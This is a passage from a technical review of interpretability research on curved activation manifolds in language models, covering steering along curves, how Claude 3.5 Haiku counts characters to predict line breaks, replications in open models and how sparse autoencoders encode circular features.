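Wurgaft and colleagues also tested surfaces. They placed unrelated words on a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a long random walk among them, from which it learned which words were neighbours. Moving along one direction of the fitted surface changed the predicted horizontal position but barely affected the vertical one. The model learned the grid from the prompt alone, so word statistics from training can't fully explain the surface's shape.

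The last case was a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Moving the activations along a straight path between two positions gave blurred or ambiguous cars, while moving them along a curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill. These frames are more convincing evidence than the 0.99 correlation between the activation and output curves, because the researchers computed the "output" probabilities from distances between activations, so the two curves were related by construction.

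In all these tasks, the answer is the variable itself, so a curve of activations at layer 28 could simply be the model preparing outputs that form a loop. Wurgaft and colleagues leave controlling intermediate quantities and behaviours such as refusal to future work. The weekday experiments by Engels and colleagues are stronger evidence that a model computes with the curve, because they changed an input that the model still had to use to work out the answer.

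### A straight line that changes two things at once

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used a variable that the text never states directly. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689". After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. The model's tokenizer has one token for every number from 0 to 999, so the next-token probabilities directly show the mean and spread the model has inferred.

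With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lie along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues tried to move activations for a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Adding half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300 brought the mean to 500 but made the distribution much wider. Following a spline through the average activations moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. They show these results in plots, without a table of effect sizes, and tested only lists of numbers.

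The result is more surprising than it may seem. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logit of a number n is

−(n − μ)²/2σ², plus a constant.

Averaging these logits for μ = 300 and μ = 700 gives exactly the logits for μ = 500 with the same σ. So the straight line would have worked if the model's outputs were perfectly normal and its logits were linear in the activation. The widening must occur because at least one of these conditions fails. The distributions may not be normal in their far tails, or the rescaling that the model applies before it computes logits may make the logits nonlinear in the activation.

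A wide distribution may also be normal for the model. When a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 halfway through, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread first grew and took about 300 more numbers to settle. The straight path may therefore lead to something like the model's ordinary state of uncertainty, which lies off the curve for σ = 100 but within the range of natural activations. Whether a path counts as "off the manifold" depends on which manifold the researcher fitted.

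Wurgaft and colleagues found a related pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. When they grouped weekday questions by the size of the number to be added, the answers formed a stack of circles, and the model was less certain of its answers on the circles for larger numbers. Steering around one of the first three circles moved the answer through the days in the right order and kept the model's uncertainty at that circle's level.

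The shifts for mean and spread also do not simply add. Sarfati and colleagues added the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread, and the result did not match the real activations for that combination. In the additive mixture of manifolds, mean and spread would therefore have to share one curved surface.

Other work tries to steer along curves without labelled values. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the activation manifold from data with an autoencoder, but it keeps the output curve and score of Wurgaft and colleagues, so the weaknesses of that score still apply. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses a nonlinear version of PCA to steer along a curved path, and applies it to safety-related behaviours and stylistic traits in two small chat models. Unlike days or months, these behaviours and traits have no established order for their intermediate states.

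### Turning up a single latent

SAE users often steer by raising the value of one latent, which adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation. If the activation lies on a curve, this generally moves it off the curve. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle, and an SAE has one latent for each day, whose decoder direction points from the centre of the circle to that day. Monday lies at (1, 0), Tuesday at an angle of 51° and Thursday at 154°.

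Raising the Tuesday latent by 1 from a starting point at Monday moves the point to an angle of 26°, halfway to Tuesday, but also increases its distance from the centre from 1 to 1.80. Raising it by 3 instead gives an angle of 39° and a distance of 3.7. As the latent increases further, the angle approaches Tuesday's without reaching it, while the distance grows without limit.

Raising the Thursday latent by 1 is worse because Thursday's direction is nearly opposite to Monday's. The two almost cancel, leaving the point 0.45 from the centre at an angle of 77°, exactly between Tuesday and Wednesday. Raising it by 2 instead moves the point to 133°, which is closer to Thursday than to Wednesday. Moving along the circle would require lowering the Monday latent at the same time.

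Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier findings that steering with single latents is often weak or brittle, but they did not measure it. The geometry in the example is certain, but its importance in real models is still a conjecture. *Why Steering Works* (2026) likewise bases its model of steering on the assumption that activations lie near a manifold and that a model's abilities decline as steering pushes activations away from it.

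The measurements so far are mixed. Wurgaft and colleagues found that leaving the curve did harm, but they moved along straight lines between averages and used no SAE latents. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues could move the weekday point anywhere between the centre and twice the radius, and the highest-ranked answer still followed the angle. The wrong distance from the centre may therefore do little harm by itself, at least to the choice of answer. The error in the angle is more serious in the example, because adding some Thursday to Monday gives an angle between Tuesday and Wednesday.

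Curvature also can't explain every failure, since it doesn't apply to features that are single directions. Steering with the difference between two averages also follows a straight line, so if a single latent steers worse than that, the cause must be something else, such as the latent covering only a small part of the curve. A direct test would compare three interventions on one variable: raising a single latent, following the straight line between two averages, and changing a whole group of latents together as they change between real examples of Monday and Thursday.

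## How a language model counts characters along a line

Steering experiments can show that a model uses a curve without showing how later layers calculate with it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced most of one such calculation, which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, uses to predict line breaks. Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends.

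People can see when a line is running out of room, but the model receives only a sequence of token numbers, which don't include the tokens' lengths. The researchers' main example has a limit of 50 characters per line, which the model can only infer from earlier lines. The current line has 42 characters and ends in "also called". The next word should be "aluminum.", which doesn't fit because it takes up ten characters with the space before it, and Haiku gives a probability of 0.79 to a newline, the character that ends a line. When the sentence is about tin instead, the word fits.

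For a larger sample, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. The latents in the study come from a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once.

### From token lengths to a count

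The calculation starts in the embedding, the table that gives each token its first activation. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the token embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages formed a circle in the first two principal components and a wave in the third. These three components explain 70% of the variance.

Attention heads then add up the lengths. An attention head is part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query, and each available token's activation by another to get a key. The dot product of the query and a token's key is that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the activations, multiplied by a third matrix.

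Gurnee and colleagues describe how a single head could count in principle. At the start of a line, all the weight is on the last newline, which contributes nothing to the output. Each later token takes a fixed share α of the weight and contributes a vector in one fixed direction, as long as the token has characters. After tokens of lengths l₁, …, lⱼ, the output along that direction is

α(l₁ + l₂ + … + lⱼ),

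which is proportional to the character count. With α = 0.05 the method works for 20 tokens, after which the newline has no weight left to give up.

Haiku's heads are cruder than this, and several of them produce the count together. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, its output represents a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once it no longer does, the line probably has about eight tokens of about five characters each, so the default output represents 40. The head then adjusts this default for the lengths of the tokens it attends to. Tokens shorter than four characters shift the output towards 10–35, and tokens of five or more shift it above 40.

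Other heads switch over after different numbers of tokens. The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, and the outputs form a curve only when added together. An estimate from the five main heads in the first layer matches the true count with an R² of 0.93. Using eleven heads from the first two layers raises this to 0.97, because the second-layer heads refine the first estimate. These estimates leave out the MLPs, the blocks of neurons in each layer, because attention affects the count about four times as much.

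### The curve and its ten latents

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components explain 95% of the variance. In the first three, the counts form something like a helix, and in the next three they twist in a more complicated way.

A linear probe alone would not have revealed that the counts lie on a curve. After layer 1, a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but a fit that good only requires one direction in which the counts rise steadily. A curve can have such a direction while also bending through five other dimensions.

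Ten crosscoder latents respond to the count. Each has a hill-shaped tuning curve, so it is active over only one range of counts, and these ranges get wider as the count grows. For most counts, two latents are active. On the word "called" in the example, the two active latents cover roughly 35–55 and 45–65 characters. The true count is 42, which is inside the first range and slightly below the second. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from these ten latents alone, the averages followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions.

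To test whether the model uses the curve, they removed its subspace, which had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. Removing a subspace can also damage other features that overlap with it, but the researchers argue that the risk is smaller here because the count is active at nearly every token, which makes superposition less likely.

In a more precise test, they changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt by replacing the activation a with

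a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activation for a count of c. They did this in three adjacent early layers, and changed the previous token to match. Changing only the part of the averages in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. The evidence for this precise control comes from one prompt.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model also needs the line's width, which it represents separately at the newline tokens, where other latents respond to the number of characters since the previous newline. Haiku computes these widths much as it computes the running count, but with a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues didn't determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, for instance by taking the longest or by giving more weight to recent ones.

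To find out how much room is left, the model has to compare the count at the current token with the width at an earlier newline. An attention head can do this because its score is a dot product. Suppose, as a simplification, that count i is at the angle ωi on a circle and width k is at the angle ωk. The dot product of the two unit vectors is

cos(ω(i − k)),

which is largest when i = k, when the line is already full. If the head's query matrix first rotates the count by an extra angle ωε, the dot product becomes

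cos(ω(i + ε − k)),

which is largest when k = i + ε, so the head gives most weight to the newline when ε characters remain. The same rotation works for every width. On a straight line through the origin, the dot product would be proportional to ik, which just grows as either number grows and has no peak where they match.

The real curves have more dimensions than a circle, but heads in Haiku use them in this way. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each count and each width, then compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, according to the archival version of the paper. After one head applies its query and key matrices, the maximum similarity is close to 1 and occurs where the width is slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

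The researchers call these boundary heads. One head isn't enough to tell how many characters remain, because its output is nearly the same at 5 as at 17. Haiku has several sets of about three heads, and the heads in each set have different offsets. In one set, the first head's output changes most at 0–10 and 15–20 characters remaining, the second's at 10–20 and the third's at 5–15. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of characters remaining spread evenly along it. Two components explain 92% of the sum's variance. Changing the position in this plane changed whether Haiku predicted a newline after "called".

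As a further test, Gurnee and colleagues looked for inputs that would confuse the heads. Some heads that normally give weight to the previous newline also give weight to "@@", which marks the start of a section in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" in the aluminum prompt, the heads put weight on it and the newline prediction failed. Most of 180 two-character strings had only a moderate effect, but a few, mostly from code, also disrupted the prediction strongly. Strings that drew more weight away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

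### Deciding whether the next word fits

The model now has an estimate i of the characters remaining on the line, and it has separately predicted the next word, which has length j. It should break the line if j is greater than i. About 90% of the way through Haiku's layers, the model represents i and j in almost perpendicular subspaces, each along a curve that bends only moderately.

To see why that helps, treat each as a straight axis, so that the activation contains

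iu + jv,

where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. The dot product with v − u is then j − i, which is positive exactly when the word doesn't fit. If both numbers shared one axis, the activation would contain only their sum, and a remaining space of 5 with a word of 8 would look the same as a remaining space of 8 with a word of 5.

Gurnee and colleagues used the averages to find a flat boundary in three dimensions and tested it on real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time, a random position where the line should break scored higher than a random position where it shouldn't. Some of the errors come from Haiku's predictions of the next word, because the test used the word that actually followed, which Haiku had to predict.

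Latents near the end of the model respond to the same comparison. Some are active only when the next word is too long and make a newline more likely, while others are active when the word just fits and make a newline less likely. The account is less complete here than for the earlier steps. It doesn't cover words of several tokens, and Haiku doesn't seem to move probability to the newline from every word that is too long.

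### Two descriptions of the same count

The ten latents resemble place cells, neurons in mammals' brains that fire when the animal is at a particular location. A rat running along a track activates one place cell after another, much as a line of text activates one latent after another. The latents that respond to characters remaining resemble boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall. The latents' ranges widen as the count grows, much as brains distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones. But unlike place cells, which are physical neurons, the latents come from a crosscoder that researchers trained to be sparse. Their local ranges could partly be a product of that training, as the simpler case of a circle shows.

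The same count can also be described as a position on the curve. The nearest point on the curve gives the count, and the distance from the origin gives the model's confidence in it.

The latents were better than probes and patching for discovering the mechanism. The researchers first tried using only probes and patching, and made little progress. They were looking for a single number stored along a straight line, didn't separate the character count from the line width, and didn't expect the width to appear only at newlines. The breakthrough came from an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents raise or lower others on a particular prompt. For one head, it linked a latent for "the previous line was 40–60 characters long" with one for "the current count is 35–50". Several count latents were active at once, with different strengths, which suggested that the count was stored along a curve.

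The researchers couldn't tell what the latents did from examples of text that activated them. Dozens seemed vaguely related to newlines, and their roles became clear only when the researchers plotted their activations against known character counts and line widths.

The comparison is easier to explain with curves than with latents. Each boundary head is a rotation when described with curves, but describing it with latents requires a separate table with an interaction strength for every pair of count and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra work a "complexity tax". They also used the geometry to make a prediction. After finding one boundary head with an almost straight output, they predicted that other heads would supply the missing curvature, and they found those heads.

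Drawing the curve requires knowing the variable and labelling every token with its value, which is easy for character counts and much harder for most concepts. Averaging by count can also mix together cases that separate latents distinguish. Three latents in the study are all active at around 20–45 characters, but one is active at every line width, another mainly on wide lines and the third mainly near the edge.

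### Why the curve ripples

Haiku's curve bends because it fits many distinguishable counts into about six dimensions. A model could avoid curves by storing the count along one direction, but then 150 counts a distance δ apart would need a vector 150δ long. Transformers rescale activations between layers, so a very long vector would also shrink everything else stored in the activation. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep them all apart, but it would take 150 dimensions.

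A small example shows the trade-off. Put 12 values on a ring, so that there are no ends to worry about. Suppose that each should have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with all the others. Write these numbers in a 12 × 12 matrix X. As with the months, every row is a shifted copy of the row above it, so the eigenvectors are waves around the ring. The eigenvalue for the wave with n cycles is

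λₙ = 1 + cos(2πn/12).

For n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, this gives 2, 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0. The waves with 1 to 5 cycles again come in sine and cosine pairs, so they take up two dimensions each. Reproducing X exactly therefore takes 11 dimensions.

With fewer dimensions, the closest approximation in terms of squared error keeps the waves with the largest eigenvalues. Keeping waves with up to m cycles gives two points s steps apart the dot product

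(1/12) × [λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos(2πs/12) + … + 2λₘ cos(2πms/12)].

Dividing by the value at s = 0 gives their cosine similarity. The last column shows the total length of the loop's 12 straight steps when every point is at distance 1 from the origin.

| Dimensions | 1 step apart | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Length of loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.30 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 8.1 |
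| 7 | 0.63 | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.07 | 10.4 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |

In three dimensions the points form a circle, and neighbouring points are hard to tell apart. Each added pair of dimensions contributes a faster wave, or ripple. The ripple makes the loop longer without moving any point farther from the origin, so neighbouring points are easier to tell apart.

In the rows for five and seven dimensions, the similarity falls below zero, rises above it again and, with seven dimensions, falls once more, although the target was zero from the second step onwards. Gurnee and colleagues call this "ringing", and found it in Haiku among the average activations, the probes and the decoder directions. In superposition terms, it is interference between distant counts. The boundary heads can work despite it because softmax gives little weight to the weaker matches.

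The waves also allow a single rotation matrix to slide the whole curve along itself, which is roughly what a boundary head has to do. Moving every point one step around the ring turns the pair of coordinates with one cycle by 30°, the pair with two cycles by 60°, and so on, and the matrix applies all these turns at once. Most curves with many bends have no such matrix. In Haiku, replacing the principal components with the same number of pure waves reduces the explained variance by at most 10%, even though pure waves can't account for the widening ranges.

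Ripples also appear in a simulation that computes no eigenvectors. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled loop. In three dimensions, they formed a curve like the seam of a baseball, similar to the shapes Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years.

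The researchers describe rippled curves as optimal, but that holds for a chosen pattern of similarities and doesn't show that training optimizes for that pattern. Waves in PCA plots may also be artifacts. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics, discusses "phantom oscillations", which PCA can produce from smoothly varying data that contain none. Ringing among the decoder directions is better evidence because those directions come from the crosscoder, not PCA.

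### The same count in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so other researchers can't repeat the experiments on it. Sinii and Balagansky (*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, 2026) looked for the curve in open models instead. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a newline at the end of a line, and trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count.

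| Model | Newline accuracy | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% across the family | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across the family | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

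Most of the models had a smooth curve with the counts in order, but GPT-2's was poor. Even the largest GPT-2 reached only 19.7% accuracy, against 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia 410M, so size doesn't explain the difference. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data. A readable count isn't enough for good line breaking. Pythia 160M has a slightly better probe score than Pythia 410M but predicts far fewer newlines correctly.

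Latents in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B look similar to those found in Haiku. The 20 latents that vary most with the character count have peaks spread over almost the whole line, and many have hill-shaped tuning curves. One Llama latent peaks near 62 characters and one Gemma latent near 69. Automatically generated descriptions of the latents often didn't mention that they track the count. Projecting onto the subspace spanned by the selected latents' directions preserves most of the curve. This is a weaker test than the one on Haiku, because a projection can use any combination of the directions, whereas Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the latents' actual values.

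Using a single line width causes a larger problem. If every line is 150 characters wide, the number of characters remaining is always about 150 minus the count, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. This might partly explain why the best layers came later than in Haiku, where the count was already clear after the first two layers. Sinii and Balagansky also found that the curve in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2 makes one turn about every 155 positions, which they relate to the line width. But PCA tends to fit its slowest waves to whatever range the data cover, so a single turn over 150 counts is weak evidence that the model represents position with a period set by the line width. They also didn't change any activations, so the study doesn't test whether these models use the curve.

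### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

Gurnee and colleagues also found rippled curves for the row and column of a table cell, which suggests that Haiku uses the same geometry for other kinds of position. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, an ICML workshop paper, tested how far this extends in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They studied bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, table row and column, and a number's order of magnitude, from 0 for single digits to 8 for hundreds of millions.

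For each variable, the researchers averaged the activations at each value and counted how many principal components explained 90% of the variance among these averages. They also tested linear probes on new examples and, for the Gemma models, plotted the tuning curves of SAE latents.

| Variable | Components needed for 90% | Probe score on new examples | Latents in the Gemma models |
|---|---|---|---|
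| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% | Some peak at particular depths |
| Table column | 1 | 98–100% | – |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 94–95% | Mostly mark zero indentation |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% | Mostly mark the first row |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | Irregular |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that models form clean one-dimensional manifolds for variables they can read from the current token, such as bracket depth and table column, and more complicated manifolds for variables that depend on other tokens or on meaning.

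The evidence for bracket depth doesn't support this well. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical and only depth 0 differs clearly, so the one large component mostly separates "outside any brackets" from "inside". The probe was over 99% accurate on its training examples but only 53–57% on new ones. A bracket's depth also depends on all the earlier brackets, and a cell's column on the earlier separators, so neither is simply a property of the current token.

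The measure is also a problem because it counts embedding dimensions. A variable that needs only one component lies close to a straight line. Haiku's character count has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it needs six components to capture 95% of the variance, so by this standard it would look less clean than bracket depth.

The negative result for orders of magnitude is more informative. The averages show no clear order in PCA plots, and the latents' tuning curves are erratic. Bassi and Tomar also stress that none of the top 20 latents rises or falls steadily with magnitude, but most of Haiku's count latents don't either. The numbers came from ordinary web text, where a price, a date and a population differ in much more than size, so the averages may have mixed several curves that would have stayed separate if every number had appeared in the same sentence. The probes show that the models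 represent some information about magnitude, but this study found no curve for it.

Bassi and Tomar tested how concentrated the information was by replacing a token's position in the three leading components with that of a token with a different value. For indentation in Gemma 2 2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy by 49 percentage points, while the same replacement in three random directions barely changed it. Accuracy dropped by a large amount for every variable, including magnitude. Bassi and Tomar note that they didn't test whether the replacement changes the model's output.

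They also looked for heads that transform the manifolds. They measured the distances between the averages before and after applying a head's query matrix, and defined the head's "twist" score as 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances. For indentation, the highest score in Qwen3 was 0.80, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and the strongly twisting heads in Qwen3 kept the indentation levels roughly in order. For magnitude, the highest score in Qwen3 was 0.72, but its heads scrambled the order.

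A high score means that a head distorts the manifold. Boundary heads do something different, and a head that only rotated the manifold would score exactly zero, because rotation leaves all distances unchanged. Finding a boundary head requires checking whether the head aligns two curves, such as those for a count and a limit, at a constant offset. Bassi and Tomar had only one curve for each variable, so their scores don't show whether Gemma 2 or Qwen3 compares quantities the way Haiku does.

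## How a sparse autoencoder can encode a circle

The way researchers train SAEs and crosscoders may partly explain why the ten latents that respond to Haiku's character count have hill-shaped responses. A circle is the simplest curve that can show this. Suppose a weekday or an angle determines where the activation lies on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the SAE has n decoder directions of length 1, evenly spaced around the same circle. The calculations for this example are elementary geometry and don't come from the papers.

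### Why a penalty on activation values favours more directions

Neighbouring directions are δ = 2π/n apart. Take a point x that lies at an angle θ from direction d₀, on the way to the next direction, d₁. If only these two latents are active and they rebuild the point exactly, then z₀d₀ + z₁d₁ = x, which has one solution:

z₀ = sin(δ − θ)/sin δ and z₁ = sin θ/sin δ.

At θ = 0 the first latent does all the work, and at θ = δ the second does. The two values add up to

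z₀ + z₁ = cos(θ − δ/2)/cos(δ/2).

This is 1 at either end and largest in the middle, where the point is farthest from both directions. Averaging over θ from 0 to δ gives

mean sum = tan(π/n)/(π/n).

| Directions n | Mean sum of latent values |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 |
| 4 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

The sum is at least 1, because the point is at distance 1 from the origin and each unit of latent value covers a distance of at most 1. For large n, the excess over 1 is about 3.3/n², so doubling n cuts it by three-quarters.

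The reconstruction is perfect in every row of the table, so the rows differ only in the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum. An SAE with that penalty therefore has a lower loss with more directions on the circle, even though four already reconstruct it perfectly. Going from 4 to 8 directions lowers the sum by 0.218, while going from 8 to 24 lowers it by only another 0.049.

### What a one-pass encoder can compute

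An SAE's encoder computes each latent as ReLU(w·x + b) rather than solving for the best two latents at each point. On a circle, w·x is a cosine wave in the point's angle, so a latent's tuning curve is the part of a cosine wave above some threshold, which is a hill with a rounded top.

With four directions, the encoder can produce the ideal code exactly. The directions form two opposite pairs, δ is 90°, and z₀ = sin(90° − θ) = cos θ. Each latent has a bias of zero and is active on half the circle. With more than four directions, the ideal tuning curve has a sharp peak at the latent's own direction and slopes down to zero at its two neighbours. A single cosine wave has no sharp peak, so the encoder can only approximate the ideal code.

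The encoder can still rebuild the circle exactly with any even number of directions from four upwards. If φⱼ is the angle between the point and direction j, the values

zⱼ = (4/n) × ReLU(cos φⱼ)

do so, with every latent active on half the circle. But the mean sum is then 4/π, or 1.273, for every n. Extra latents save nothing if they all keep these wide ranges.

Using eight directions helps only if the encoder raises its thresholds, which introduces some error. Suppose each latent becomes inactive exactly at its neighbours' directions. Two latents are then active at almost every point, and with the best overall scale their activations sum to 1.054 on average. The reconstruction is slightly wavy, with a mean squared error of 0.009. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, and each code scaled down to minimize the total loss, that loss is 0.123 for four directions and 0.112 for eight. No number of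 directions could bring it below 0.0975.

Michaud and colleagues saw this small incentive when they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of fixed radius. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the decoder directions spread around the circle, and each latent was active on a shorter arc as the number of latents grew. The loss fell gradually and levelled off only after dozens of latents represented the circle. When the radius varied, the incentive largely disappeared.

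### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In subspace capture, a fixed group of latents, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, reconstructs every point to within a small error ε. For a circle, that means two latents. The other two are forms of tiling, in which different latents cover different parts of the manifold. Tiling is possible when the SAE has more latents for the manifold than the embedding dimension requires. In shattering, the sets of latents active at different places on the manifold hardly overlap. In dilution, these sets overlap heavily, but no small fixed group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

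The difference is easiest to see by moving a point around the circle:

- **Capture.** If latent values could be negative, two perpendicular latents with the values cos θ and sin θ would be enough. Both would be in use at all but four points of the circle, and neither would belong to any particular stretch.
- **Shattering.** Suppose there are twelve latents and the SAE may use only one at a time, as in a TopK SAE with k = 1. The first latent is active from 15° before its direction to 15° after it. Then it switches off and the next one switches on. Each value stays between 0.97 and 1, so most of the information about the angle is in which latent is active.
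- **Dilution.** Give the same twelve latents thresholds of zero and let any number be active. About six are active at any point. For every 30° that the point moves, one latent drops out behind it and another joins ahead, while the rest change gradually.

| Code | Latents | Active at a typical point | Mean sum | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three directions, all in use | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
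| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 2 | 1.273 | 0 |
| Shattering | 12 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.023 |
| Dilution | 12 | 6 | 1.273 | 0 |

Reconstruction error doesn't show which of these codes an SAE is using, since three of the four reconstruct the circle perfectly. The L1 penalty doesn't reliably distinguish them either. It is the same for the diluted code as for the two opposite pairs, although the diluted code uses three times as many latents at once. A penalty on the number of active latents, such as JumpReLU's, would be three times as large for the diluted code. In a TopK SAE, the outcome depends on how many of the k active latents are left for the circle after the other features in the activation are encoded. The SAE has to shatter the circle if only one is left, but can dilute it if there are many.

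Under shattering, Bhalla and colleagues expect the number of latents to grow with the size of the manifold, since a longer curve needs more latents to cover it. Under dilution, several latents cover every stretch, so the number of latents is often ten times the embedding dimension or more. They consider dilution the real problem for interpretation, because a diluted circle has neither the small, fixed group of latents of a captured circle nor the clean division of a shattered one. They place the SAEs they trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly in the diluted category.

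### When two latents are enough

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an idealised decoder captures a manifold in a flat k-dimensional subspace if k of the SAE's decoder directions span that subspace, the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is small. The capture error is then of the same order as the reconstruction error. Coherence is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two decoder directions in the dictionary.

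For a circle, k = 2, so the first condition requires two decoder directions that lie in the circle's plane and don't point along the same line. The theorem assumes these directions exist but doesn't show that training would find them. The L1 calculation above gives one reason training might produce a larger set.

The second condition becomes a coherence below 1/3, so the lines along any two decoder directions must be more than about 70.5° apart. This prevents other latents from replacing the two that span the plane. Unrelated latents can easily meet the condition, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016. But three directions in the same plane can't meet it, because two of any three lines through a point in a plane are at most 60° apart, so assuming the condition already rules out tiling.

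The third condition ensures that the dictionary reconstructs the circle well. If the reconstructions are poor, we learn little about the circle from knowing which latents produce them.

The idealised decoder is orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and picks the best match for what remains. After each step, it recalculates the values for all the directions chosen so far. On the circle, it would pick one of the two directions, then the other, and then stop. Its values can be positive or negative.

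An SAE's latent values can't be negative, so two latents can reach only the wedge between their directions, which is a quarter of the circle if the directions are perpendicular. A circle centred on the origin therefore needs at least three latents. With three directions 120° apart, the values (2/3)(1 + cos φⱼ) rebuild the circle exactly, where φⱼ is the angle between the point and direction j. All three latents are active at almost every point. Using two perpendicular pairs of opposite directions requires a fourth latent, but the latent values have a much smaller sum.

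Neither code meets the theorem's conditions, because directions 120° apart have a coherence of 0.5 and opposite directions have a coherence of 1, the highest possible. The theorem therefore does not apply to the smallest codes that a real SAE could use for a centred circle.

Two latents can encode the whole circle if the constant c that the SAE adds to every reconstruction is set to −(d₁ + d₂). This moves the corner of a right-angled wedge far enough for the wedge to contain the circle, and the latents take the values 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ. But c is the same for every input, so on text that mentions no weekday, both latents would have to take the value 1 to cancel it. An SAE that treated hundreds of circles this way would have hundreds of latents active at every token. The proof likewise moves any offset of the manifold into the SAE's bias, which is harmless for a feature that is always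 present but not for one that is usually absent.

A circle is easier to capture if its plane misses the origin. Weekday mentions may have a component that is the same for every day, which would shift the circle away from the origin at right angles to its plane. Three latents that each point partly along this component can then reconstruct every point on the circle with non-negative values, and all three are zero when no weekday is present. If the centre is √2 radii from the origin, the three directions can be perpendicular, which easily meets the coherence condition for k = 3. PCA plots can't show whether a real model's circle is shifted this way, because PCA subtracts the mean first.

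A trained encoder also falls short of the idealised decoder because it finds its values in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) notes that this may give a worse code than a search would, a shortfall known as the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step can't recover every sparse code when there are more latents than dimensions. This proof concerns the worst case. Earlier results show that such encoders can do well on typical data if their weights start close to the right directions, and methods with several steps can come close to the best code. On the circle, the gap appears as the missing corners in the tuning curves for eight directions.

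The theorem also treats the circle in isolation. If an activation contains four circles, the decoder has to find eight directions, and the classical result behind the theorem requires a coherence below 1/15.

### How the encoder limits what a latent can detect

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) traces such limits to the encoder's design. It shows that common encoders first compute a list of numbers, v = Wx + b, and then process it differently. ReLU moves v to the nearest list without negative entries. TopK moves it to the nearest list that also has at most k entries above zero. JumpReLU combines a shifted ReLU with a step function that switches each latent fully on or off.

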